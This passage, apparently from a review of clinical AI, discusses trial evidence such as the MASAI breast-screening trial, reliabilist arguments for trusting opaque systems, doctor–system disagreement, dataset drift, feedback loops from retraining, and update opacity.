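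The fourth premise assumes that a more accurate system leads to more accurate decisions. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) collects evidence that it may not. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 53.9% with help from a system that was right 86% of the time and 55.5% without it, largely because those who disagreed with the system kept their own answer 72% of the time. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates, and those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they stopped making an effort. None of the participants in these experiments were doctors. Trials would have to determine whether a black box still produces better final decisions in clinical care, and Buijsman accepts that if it does, an argument from outcomes cannot count against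 it.

### Trials of AI in care and tests against physicians

The strongest evidence comes from breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomised about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. The AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström, Josefsson, Sartor and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers that screening found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) covers two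 years of follow-up, including interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening round and the next.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

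The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), but the trial was large enough to rule out a rise of a fifth or more. Radiologists found more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The trial provides the kind of proof London asks for, and does so for a neural network that no radiologist could follow from pixel to score. However, a radiologist still read every mammogram, so this is evidence for a radiologist working with the system rather than the system alone.

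Results from outside randomised trials are similar. Eisemann, Bunk, Mukama and colleagues, in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), compared screening with and without AI among 463,094 women in Germany. Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not correct for.

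There is less evidence from live care for generative systems. Korom, Kiptinness, Adan and colleagues, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Kenya, where some clinicians had a language model that checked their notes and warned them of possible errors. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The study did not show that these clinicians' patients recovered better.

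AI systems now often diagnose written cases more accurately than physicians. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult published cases into step-by-step exercises. The paper's AI system reached the right diagnosis in about 80% of them, while experienced physicians, who were not allowed to look anything up, managed about 20%. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2024, extended in 2025) made a fairer comparison, using the records of real emergency patients in Boston. With only the information available at triage, OpenAI's o1 model named the right diagnosis or one very close to it for about two thirds of the patients, while two senior physicians did so for roughly half.

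Hatherley wrote in 2025 that cases in which a system is demonstrably more reliable than a human expert "occur rarely (if at all)". That is out of date for diagnosis from a written record, and developers have since replaced the models in these studies with stronger ones. His claim remains closer to the truth for a doctor's work as a whole, which includes examining patients and gathering the information that goes into the record.

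Evidence from medicine also supports Buijsman's worry about combining people and systems. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo, Hom and colleagues gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4. Physicians with the model scored 76% on diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for those without it, but the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Members of the public did worse still in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), by Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues. When the models were given written scenarios directly, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who had to describe the same scenarios to a model identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group using whatever sources they liked. A hospital that wants proof of reliability therefore has to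 test the system with the people who will use it.

### Computational reliabilism

According to a theory called computational reliabilism, a doctor is entitled to believe an AI system's output about the next patient if the system has passed a good trial. The theory adapts the work of the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, but a good cup from an unreliable machine gives no such assurance.

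Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply the idea to computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to check. Their principle can be put like this:

If a person comes to believe a claim because of a reliable simulation, they are justified in believing it at that time.

They also state it as a comparison of probabilities:

P(next result is trustworthy, given a reliable process) > P(next result is trustworthy, given an unreliable process that was right by luck)

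Durán and Jongsma extend this to medicine, using the example of a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. If the system is reliable, staff have good grounds to believe the dose is right, even though they cannot follow the calculation. They judge reliability by four indicators from the earlier work. The last column applies each indicator to a sepsis alert.

| Indicator | What people check | For a sepsis alert |
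|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Whether the software computes what its designers intended, and whether results match observation | Recompute sample scores, then compare alerts with later diagnoses |
| Robustness analysis | Whether models built in different ways agree | Train other kinds of model and see if they flag the same patients |
| History of successes and failures | How earlier uses turned out | Collect results from other hospitals |
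| Expert knowledge | Whether specialists find the method and results credible | Have sepsis doctors review the inputs and the missed cases |

The indicators do not carry equal weight. Durán and Formanek consider expert opinion alone weak, because it may be idiosyncratic, and mathematical verification much stronger, but they do not say how to measure the difference or combine the indicators. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) groups the indicators into three broader types: technical performance, scientific practice and acceptance by the communities concerned.

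A system can be accurate without being reliable in this sense. In 2016 two computer scientists trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals, and it was right about 95% of the time. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still judges it unreliable, because no sound science supports inferring from someone's face that they are a criminal.

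That verdict is surely right, but it depends on knowing what information the network used. Experts could dismiss the classifier because its makers said it worked from faces. When a model draws on hundreds of entries in a patient's record, experts may need to know which ones matter before they can judge whether the method makes sense. Durán and Jongsma partly accept this, since they count transparency as one more indicator of reliability, though not a sufficient one.

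They also argue that explaining a black box with a second algorithm only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the second algorithm can be trusted. This is a sound objection to post hoc explanations, but not to a model that people can read directly. Reliabilism has a similar problem. Durán and Formanek require the methods used to show that a system is reliable to be reliable too, and they say they cannot answer where this chain ends. In practice it ends when a regulator or hospital decides it has enough evidence, which is reasonable but leaves the standard of proof open.

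A doctor who is justified in believing a system's prediction must still decide how to act on it. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a system that predicts sepsis in premature babies. Two doctors trust its prediction equally and both are trying to be safe, but one gives antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Because the system is reliable, both can accept its estimate of the risk, but they still have to weigh the harm of treating too early against the harm of treating too late. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) also distinguish believing a result from being right to act on it, and they remain more worried about such algorithms than Durán and Jongsma are.

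### When the doctor and the system disagree

When a doctor who has examined a patient recommends one treatment and a black-box system recommends another, the doctor must decide whether to defer to the system. Hatherley, citing work by Krishnan and by Grote and Berens, calls this the reconciliation problem. Grote and Berens compare it to a disagreement between two equally competent experts with the same evidence, except that the doctor cannot get an explanation from the system.

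Reliabilism suggests deferring to whichever of the two is more reliable, but reliability depends on which patients we count. For example, 1,000 patients might each need a yes-or-no diagnosis, and 100 of them might belong to a group that was rare in the training data.

| | First group (900) | Second group (100) | All patients (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System correct | 828 (92%) | 70 (70%) | 898 (89.8%) |
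| Doctor correct | 792 (88%) | 85 (85%) | 877 (87.7%) |

The system is better overall, but a hospital that always followed it would get 15 more diagnoses wrong in the second group than the doctor would. Following the system for the first group and the doctor for the second would give 913 correct diagnoses, more than either achieves alone. To do that, the hospital would have to know that the second group exists and have enough data on it. If the original study had included only 20 such patients, its estimate of 70% would have had a 95% confidence interval from about 50% to 90%, too wide to show that the doctor was better.

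The overall figures also don't show how often the system is right when it and the doctor disagree. If their errors are independent, they will disagree about roughly 163 patients in the first group, and the system will be right in 61% of those cases rather than 92%. In the second group they will disagree about 36 patients, and the system will be right in only 29% of cases. If both tend to fail on the same difficult patients, they will disagree less often, and the more accurate of the two will be right in a larger share of the disagreements. A doctor with no other information therefore does best by following whichever is more accurate in each group. But the system's advantage in a disagreement may be much smaller than its accuracy suggests, and one extra fact about the patient can outweigh it.

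Doctors often know a relevant fact that the system lacks, such as a recent trip abroad that a patient mentioned but nobody entered in the record. Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) disputes that there is an important black box problem. According to Buijsman, Krishnan suggests that a user only needs to know which features the system considered. Buijsman doubts this, because showing people how much each feature counted has mostly failed to improve their decisions in experiments. But a doctor could at least see from a plain list of inputs that the trip was missing, and such a list takes almost no effort to provide.

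In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes the pragmatic view that opacity matters to the extent that it threatens a model's performance on new patients or clinicians' ability to make good decisions with it. On that view, a hospital could tolerate an opaque model with good evidence on both points, but should worry about one with only a high average score.

### Reasons a doctor can argue with

Explanations might also make doctors better at their work. In *Critical Engagement*, Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026) imagine a doctor who favours one treatment until a transparent model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. The doctor looks into it, learns that people of that ethnicity more often carry a genetic disposition to a certain disease, and changes the plan. If the model had been wrong about the link, the doctor might have noticed that too.

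With a black box, the same doctor faces a dilemma. If the system is more accurate than the doctor, keeping to the first plan probably means choosing the worse option. Following the system's recommendation means acting against their own judgement without knowing what was wrong with it, which Lim and colleagues regard as a loss of integrity. They consider it worse still if the doctor invents a reason for the recommendation and passes it on to the patient.

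The appeal to integrity is the weaker part of this argument. Doctors routinely revise their opinions after an unexpected laboratory result or a specialist's advice without reworking the reasoning behind it, and patients care more about getting the right treatment than about whether their doctor's convictions stay intact. The point about learning is stronger, and an example mentioned by Lim and colleagues supports it. A cardiac arrest model used creatinine, a marker of kidney function, which led researchers to include creatinine in a new score for choosing patients for a form of life support. An equally accurate opaque model might have helped the patients it was used for, but researchers would not have got that idea from it.

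How much this benefits patients in ordinary care is uncertain. Lim and colleagues concede that in their first example the patient would have done just as well if the doctor had simply followed an opaque model. The gain must come from catching errors and from better judgement later, but so far explanations have been better at persuading doctors than at helping them catch errors. The argument also applies only to explanations that closely match what the model does. Lim and colleagues therefore present it as only one reason to prefer transparent systems, which greater accuracy may outweigh.

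Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, take a different view, although Savulescu is an author of both papers. They argue that people need to understand why a decision is correct, which matters more than how the algorithm reached it. A second system could supply these reasons, perhaps by citing trials and the patient's own goals. Lim and colleagues warn that a system built to justify every recommendation would be like a skilled speaker hired to defend whatever the doctor decides. This is a serious risk with language models. It would be smaller if the second system could also report that it had found no good justification for a recommendation. Researchers could test this by giving it wrong recommendations.

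### What patients can demand from institutions

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure bases the case for explanation on what citizens are owed rather than on what doctors need. Maclure relies on the idea of public reason, associated with John Rawls, which requires those who exercise power over others to give reasons that the people affected could accept whatever their religion or philosophy. On this view, because health is a vital interest, an organisation that uses an algorithm to make decisions about it must be able to explain and justify those decisions.

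Maclure is not persuaded by London's point that human judgement is also opaque, because institutions compensate for that opacity. A judge may have hidden motives, but a court must publish grounds that others can examine and appeal. Maclure sees nothing comparable for black-box AI.

In *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Da Silva (2023) replies that medicine already has such institutions. Before a product reaches a patient, it may go through ethics review, clinical trials and a regulator's assessment of safety. In Canada, a province may study its cost and benefit before deciding to pay for it, and the doctor who uses it must still meet professional standards. Each step produces reasons that people can inspect and dispute, and none requires an account of the model's inner workings. Da Silva admits that some products escape parts of this scrutiny and that standards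 of evidence are often too low, but would raise those standards instead of banning unexplained systems.

This reply is convincing for a system that helps to detect disease. A woman whose mammogram gets a high score goes on to further imaging and perhaps a biopsy, and the biopsy result gives her a reason for treatment that does not depend on the score. The reply is less convincing when a system helps to decide who gets the last intensive care bed, although Da Silva believes it extends to rationing. The institutions can tell a patient who loses out why the hospital may use the system, but not whether the system made a mistake in this case, and no later test will settle the matter. Buijsman's proposal fits this difference by allowing hospitals to use opaque systems in supporting roles, as long as a person can explain the final decision without appealing to the system's output.

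### What a proof of reliability covers

The MASAI researchers tested version 1.7 of Transpara on women screened at four sites in Sweden in 2021 and 2022. A hospital that runs a later version elsewhere can reasonably be encouraged by the trial, but it is assuming that its software and setting are similar to those in the trial. Reliabilism has the same limit, because it holds that a reliable process justifies belief only in that process's own results. If the developer retrains the model, m in the formal statement no longer refers to the process whose reliability justified the trust.

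People may not adjust when an AI system becomes less accurate. Buijsman describes an experiment in which participants solved puzzles with a chatbot that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and they relied on it just as much after its accuracy fell.

An update can also make a system worse for some patients while barely changing its overall accuracy. Suppose the developer of the diagnostic system above retrains it, and its accuracy rises from 92% to 93% in the first group but falls from 70% to 60% in the second. It is now right for 897 patients in 1,000 instead of 898, but ten more of the 100 patients in the smaller group get a wrong diagnosis. A doctor who had good grounds for trusting the old version would have to work out again for which patients to trust the new one.

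## How a deployed system changes, and why a frozen one also goes out of date

A hospital might prefer to keep the version that did well in the trial, because an update can make a system worse for some patients, but freezing the software stops only one source of change. The hospital will still buy new scanners, admit different patients and adopt new treatments. A system that works well will also change the outcomes it predicts.

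### What an update changes

The simplest update is a new threshold, which leaves every score as it was.

Recalibration corrects the scores so that they match how often patients now develop sepsis. A common method uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a score p:

log-odds of new score = a + b × log-odds of old score

The developer estimates a and b from recent patients. As long as b is positive, the ranking of patients stays the same, but some near the threshold may cross it.

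To retrain a model, the developer runs the training algorithm again on newer data, which can change every parameter and therefore the ranking. Fine-tuning starts from the existing parameters and adjusts some or all of them, for example with records from a new hospital. More data does not always improve a model. Hatherley cites research in which extra training data sometimes lowered overall accuracy and worsened results for the group of patients that the model already served worst.

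A developer may also replace the model without changing the interface, as Epic did with its sepsis alert in 2022. Replacing the foundation model under a generative tool can change any feature of the output, including its wording, length and errors.

Organisations also differ in how they decide when to update. Under conventional updating, they fix a model when users complain or an occasional audit finds a problem. Under dynamic updating, they monitor performance constantly but still release each new version separately. Under continuous updating, they keep collecting new data and feeding it into the model, to improve it as well as maintain it. Marketed devices are generally locked, so continuous updating of clinical AI is still mostly a research subject.

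Continuous updating has its own dangers, as Hatherley and Sparrow (2023) describe in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*. A model may overwrite what it learned earlier as it learns from new patients, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. An attacker who tampers with the data can also do more harm, because a doctored scan that would spoil only one output in a locked system can affect every later patient in a system that keeps learning.

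### One product, many versions

Suppose a hospital retrains its sepsis model between January and June, and the score for the same measurements rises from 0.18 to 0.24. Hatherley and Sparrow call this change over time diachronic evolution. A second hospital's copy, which has learned from different patients, might give those measurements a score of 0.12 in June. Differences between copies at the same moment are synchronic variation.

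Any update that alters a system's outputs causes diachronic evolution, or change over time. When sites update their copies separately, as they can with the second version of Epic's model, the result is synchronic variation, or differences between copies in use at the same time. If 50 hospitals each retrain their copy once a year, after four years they will have produced 200 different models under one product name. A study at one of these hospitals would be direct evidence about only one of the 200.

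Developers can avoid this by sending every hospital the same version. They can still learn from all the hospitals through federated learning, in which each site trains on its own records and shares the resulting parameter changes instead of the records. Federated learning requires computing equipment and common data formats that many hospitals lack. A shared model may also be less accurate than a local one for patients at an unusual hospital.

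### Three kinds of drift

A model with fixed parameters can still give worse results if the patients or the data change. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, set out the consensus of an expert group hosted by the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. They define three kinds of drift according to which probabilities change, where X is the model's inputs and y is the outcome it predicts.

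| Kind of drift | What changes | Clinical causes |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate drift | P(X), the mix of inputs | An ageing population, a new scanner, a different selection of patients |
| Target drift | P(y), how common the outcome is | A pandemic, a vaccine, a hospital that applies a different definition of sepsis |
| Concept drift | P(y given X), the outcome to expect from the same inputs | A revised threshold for diagnosing diabetes, a new system of disease codes |

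The review includes a study by de Vries and colleagues of an AI system for breast screening. The rate at which the system recalled women for further tests tripled after a minor software update to the mammography equipment slightly altered the images, even though nobody had changed the AI model.

Even the file format in which a hospital saves its images can change a model's output. Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026), in *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, exported a single eye scan in three formats and gave each copy to a model that outlines the layers of the eye. The copies differed only slightly in their pixels, but the model outlined the layers correctly on one, broke up the outline of the retina on another, and missed a membrane on the third. A hospital that upgrades its image archive could therefore cause drift without anyone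 in the clinic noticing.

Covariate drift does not always make a model less accurate. Rotalinti and colleagues explain that when patients' average age rises, a model may still rank them correctly, but more of them will score above the treatment threshold. The ward then has more patients to treat. Concept drift is more serious because the relationship the model learned no longer holds.

Rotalinti and colleagues also count a new decision threshold as a cause of concept drift. It is clearer to call this an update, because a threshold determines what staff do about a score and does not affect how lactate relates to sepsis.

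Drift may also appear within days of a new guideline or device, or build up over five to ten years as the population changes. Several causes often act together. For example, COVID-19 vaccination made the disease less common and infected people less likely to die, so it caused both target and concept drift. The review advises staff to check first whether performance has fallen, then whether the patients or measurements have changed, and then whether the definitions have. According to the review, there is no settled way to work out how much each cause contributes to a decline.

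### A frozen alert when sepsis becomes rarer

The sepsis alert from the first section had a sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90%, on a ward where 100 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis. Suppose better infection control halves the number of cases and nothing else changes.

| Per 1,000 admissions | 100 cases of sepsis | 50 cases of sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 80 | 40 |
| False alerts | 90 | 95 |
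| Missed cases | 20 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 47% | 30% |

The software and its sensitivity, specificity and AUROC have not changed. Fewer patients with sepsis go without an alert. But 70% of alerts are now false, up from 53%, and staff may reasonably start to take them less seriously.

The scores have also become too high. If a score of 0.2 used to mean a 20% risk of sepsis, the odds at that score were 0.25. The overall odds on the ward have fallen from 100/900 to 50/950, which multiplies the odds at every score by 0.47. A score of 0.2 now means odds of about 0.12, or an 11% risk.

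Recalibration would correct this by subtracting about 0.75 from every patient's log-odds. But if the hospital left the threshold at 0.2, only patients whose old score was above about 0.35 would trigger an alert, and the system would miss a larger share of sepsis cases than before. The hospital has to determine whether it chose 0.2 because a 20% risk justified a doctor's time, or because that setting caught enough of the cases.

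This one event meets the definitions of all three kinds of drift, because sepsis is rarer, fewer patients have abnormal measurements, and a patient with any given set of measurements is less likely to have sepsis. The example also assumes that patients with sepsis look the same as before. If infection control had mainly prevented the severe cases, the remaining ones would be harder to detect and sensitivity would fall too.

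### How a successful alert spoils its own records

A system can also cause drift by working well. Suppose a sepsis alert flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would deteriorate without early treatment. Staff treat the flagged patients and prevent 40 of those deteriorations, so the hospital records only 20. An auditor may conclude from these records that the alert raised 80 false alarms, when it raised 40. If the developer retrains the model on the same records, the new model will estimate such patients' risk at 20%. Staff who trust the new score may then treat fewer of them.

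Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, worked out what happens if a developer keeps doing this. They write each new score as a function of the one before it:

new score = h(old score)

A high score leads to more treatment, which lowers the recorded risk. The function h therefore slopes downward, and successive scores rise and fall around the value at which the new score equals the old one. If staff respond only mildly to changes in the score, the scores settle at that value. If the slope of h at that value is −1 or steeper, the scores end up swinging between two values instead.

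Suppose the 100 flagged patients receive more intensive treatment in proportion to their scores, so that h(z) = 0.6 − ⅔z. The developer retrains the model each year on the latest year's records.

| Version | Score it gives these patients | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 20 |
| First retraining | 20% | 47 |
| Second retraining | 47% | 29 |
| Third retraining | 29% | 41 |
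| After many retrainings | 36% | 36 |

The last version is perfectly calibrated, since it predicts that 36 patients will deteriorate and 36 do. Yet 16 more deteriorate than with the original version, because staff treat patients less intensively. If staff instead treated everyone with a score above 50% and nobody below it, the score would alternate between 60% and 20% indefinitely.

Liley and colleagues also proved that a model's measured performance can fall even when its developer adopts a better method of fitting it. Their analysis assumes that the developer ignores all earlier records and that staff respond to a given score in the same way every year. Neither assumption is quite true of a real hospital, so the exact swings matter less than the model's tendency to underestimate the risk of patients whom treatment has helped.

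Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, estimated how large the effect could be. They used the records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate clinicians acting on a model's predictions, varying how often the clinicians did so and how well the treatment worked. After a single retraining, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, with sensitivity held at 90%. A new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% if the hospital had already been using another model to prevent kidney injury. When both models were used together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

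The problem in the kidney example is particularly awkward for hospitals because one model can spoil the training data for a future model. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every scenario, and suggest that hospitals may have to record when a model was in use.

One remedy is to keep a hold-out set, a group of patients whose doctors do not see the model's score. The developer then retrains the model only on these patients' records, which the score has not influenced. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) discusses this approach using the example of QRISK3, a British score for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins. Patients in the hold-out set can receive all the same treatments, but they lose whatever benefit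 the score brings. That loss may be tolerable for a ten-year risk, but it is hard to defend for a sepsis alert that saves lives within hours.

A developer could instead train a model to predict what would happen to a patient under a specified treatment. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) favour this approach where possible, but it requires good data on who received treatment and why, ideally from a randomised trial. Chislett and colleagues doubt that most British health services could record how much a score influenced each decision.

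### How a harmful model can look accurate

When a treatment is scarce or has serious side effects, doctors may reserve it for patients who seem likely to do well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that in such cases a prediction model can hurt patients while its measured performance stays the same or improves.

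They give the example of a hospital that offers radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people. It builds a model to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the better prospects, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited most. With invented figures for 100 patients of each type, the result might look like this:

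| | Everyone treated | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 50 | 30 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die, and the AUROC rises because the difference between the two groups has grown. An auditor who checked only how well the model ranked patients would count its introduction as a success.

A calibration check would detect a change, because the model predicted that 50 patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 30 did. It would not show whether the change was good or bad, since the successful sepsis alert fails the same check, with 60 deteriorations predicted and 20 recorded. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for choosing treatment. Such a model either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only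 for patients to whom the change made no difference.

Their proofs cover a simple case where the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses a single yes-or-no feature. But the example does not depend on anything unusual, and retraining can make such harm permanent. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that gives a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital does not offer ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, to anyone below 10%. Similar patients go without it and die, and the retrained model puts their chance at 0%. Even if ECMO improved enough to save these patients, the hospital's records would never show it, because none of them would receive it.

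### How much performance has fallen in practice

Most of the recent measurements come from researchers who ran a frozen model on records from later years, not from systems in daily use. These researchers generally find that the model continues to rank patients well for years while its calibration gets worse.

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on emergency department visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients would need a bed. They then tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. The frozen model's AUROC averaged 0.875, slightly higher than the 0.860 on its training data. But the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies roughly quadrupled, from 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points, and the forecast of beds needed was wrong by an average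 of 7.4 a day. The worst quarter was early 2022, when the region had its first large wave of COVID-19.

*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* reports a similar pattern for a model that predicted severe tooth loss from survey answers. Its AUROC fell only from 0.864 to 0.850 between 2016 and 2024. The number of cases it predicted was almost exactly right in 2016 but about 27% too high by 2024.

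A model trained on old data can still rank patients fairly well. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, researchers in Hong Kong trained a separate model on each year of data from 2008 to 2017 and tested them all on patients from 2018. The AUROC was 0.852 for the model trained on 2008 data and 0.878 for the one trained on 2017 data. The highest, 0.881, came from the model trained on 2013 data.

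Performance fell more for suicide risk prediction, even with methods designed to resist drift. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) found that the AUROC of models built with its own method was 2.6% lower on average when the training data were two years old than when they were current, and 7.7% lower when they were eight years old. With another method, eight-year-old data lowered the AUROC by only 5.2%, but its models performed worse to begin with.

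There is less evidence from live use. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* describes a model for predicting death after surgery that ran within a hospital's record system. Its AUROC was significantly, though modestly, lower than in the original study. The original study included outpatients and the live system covered inpatients, so part of the difference may not be due to the passage of time.

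These results do not support a fixed expiry date for clinical models. A gradual decline over eight years is manageable, but the breast-screening system whose recalls tripled after one scanner update would have needed attention within days.

### How well retraining works

In the Australian study, retraining the model every six months raised the average AUROC to 0.893 and cut the bed error to 4.0 a day. Retraining every three months did no better. The bed error still grew over the six years, and Williams and colleagues suspect that recent changes had too little influence because each version was also trained on all the older records.

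The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), however, describes a study of feedback loops in which retraining on the full history was more robust than repeated updates on recent data alone. The two findings are compatible because old records are out of date, but many were made before the model was in use, so its effects have not distorted them. Which of these matters more probably depends on how strongly the model influences care.

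An update may also bring no measurable benefit. The developers of a model that predicts liver injury from the antibiotic tigecycline tested it on 380 new patients, then rebuilt it with their data added. *Predicting tigecycline-related adverse events in infected patients* reports no significant difference between the two versions (p = 0.243), but the developers still adopted the new one. With so few patients, the comparison could easily have missed a modest improvement or decline.

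Ong and colleagues argue that academic medicine has no systematic science of retraining. Researchers cannot say in general how many new cases they need, how far performance should fall before they act, or how an update will affect different groups of patients. In their own work, a model trained only on healthy eyes made large errors when outlining blood vessels at the back of diseased ones. Fine-tuning on newly labelled scans brought its output close to an expert's, but the team still had to ask how to train it on diseased eyes without making it less accurate on healthy ones.

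They also cite an international study of models that check the position of breathing tubes on chest X-rays. Continual learning gave better results across different settings than occasional fine-tuning, and both did better than the original locked model. This is encouraging, but breathing tubes are a favourable case because the X-ray shows where the tube is whatever the model predicted. The model's predictions therefore cannot corrupt the labels used for retraining, in the way they do when a prediction leads to treatment that prevents sepsis. Success in retraining models that read images is thus little evidence that retraining is safe for models that predict outcomes doctors try to prevent.

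### Silent changes to hosted language models

The seller of a tool that runs on another company's language model often cannot choose whether to freeze or retrain the model. If the company hosting the model changes it without announcing it, neither the seller nor the hospital will have any record of the update. There is little good evidence on how often this happens to clinical tools or how much it changes their outputs.

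The measurements above are also harder to apply to consultation summaries, because a summary has no single later outcome to compare it with, as a sepsis score does. A seller can instead keep a fixed set of consultations, run them through the tool at intervals and have clinicians compare the summaries. The seller has to run each consultation several times to distinguish the effect of a new version from the tool's ordinary variation. A contract that guarantees a named version would make this easier, but only until the host retires that version.

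## When an update changes the answer for the same patient

When the hospital in the last section retrained its sepsis model, the score for the same measurements rose from 0.18 in January to 0.24 in June. The alert threshold is 0.2, so only the June patient triggers an alert, and a doctor who treats both patients may wonder which score is more accurate. The June version may have learned a pattern that the January version lacked, or it may be less accurate for patients like these.

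Update opacity, as Hatherley defines it, occurs when experts who inspect a model cannot say why its current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. Hatherley treats it as a subtype of inference opacity, but inference opacity concerns a single version at a single time. Even a perfect explanation of the current version would contain no information about the earlier one.

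Suppose the system displays Shapley values, in percentage points:

| | January | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk for an average patient | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Added by lactate | 6 | 11 | +5 |
| Added by heart rate | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Score | 18 | 24 | +6 |

A doctor who sees only the June column learns that lactate mattered most, which was also true in January. The doctor needs both columns to see that lactate accounts for most of the increase in the score. Even then, the doctor doesn't know why retraining had this effect or which score is closer to the truth.

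The problem is worst for people who know the old version well. After a year on the ward, a doctor may have learned which alerts to act on at once and which to double-check. An update can make that knowledge wrong without any visible sign.

### Experiments with people whose AI changed

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested what happens to such knowledge. They hired online workers to play a game with an AI assistant called Marvin. In each round, the player saw an object and Marvin recommended labelling it "defective" or "not defective". Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. The player could instead have the right answer computed, which earned nothing.

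The researchers assigned the true labels at random, so nobody could get better at the task itself. But Marvin's mistakes followed a pattern that players could learn, such as failing on blue squares. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first. A player who accepted all of Marvin's answers would break even on average, and one who knew the pattern perfectly would earn 3.2 cents per object.

After 75 of the 150 objects, the researchers switched to a version of Marvin that was right 85% of the time. In one group, the new version failed on only some of the objects that the old one had got wrong, such as small blue squares, and the players did better than they would have without an update. In another group, it also failed on objects that the old version had judged correctly. These players did worse than if they had kept the less accurate version, because they had to learn a new pattern.

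The payoffs made this result likely. For a player who knew the pattern perfectly, the better Marvin was worth only 0.2 cents more per object, while each unexpected mistake cost 16 cents. Players also found out after every round whether they had been right. Doctors seldom get such quick feedback, so they probably learn a system's faults less thoroughly and may take longer to notice new ones.

There is no replication with clinicians, and the nearest later experiment tested a different question, whether people can tell that a model has changed. In *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023), 252 people matched portraits from the American Civil War over eight searches, and the software randomly chose one of two face recognition models for each search. The newer model found 76% of the correct matches in a benchmark, compared with 54% for the older one. It also returned about 20 results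 per search instead of 378. After each search, participants saw the number of results next to the number from the previous search and said whether the model had changed. They were right 48.9% of the time, which is no better than guessing. They reported a change slightly more often when there had been none (62%) than when there had been one (57%).

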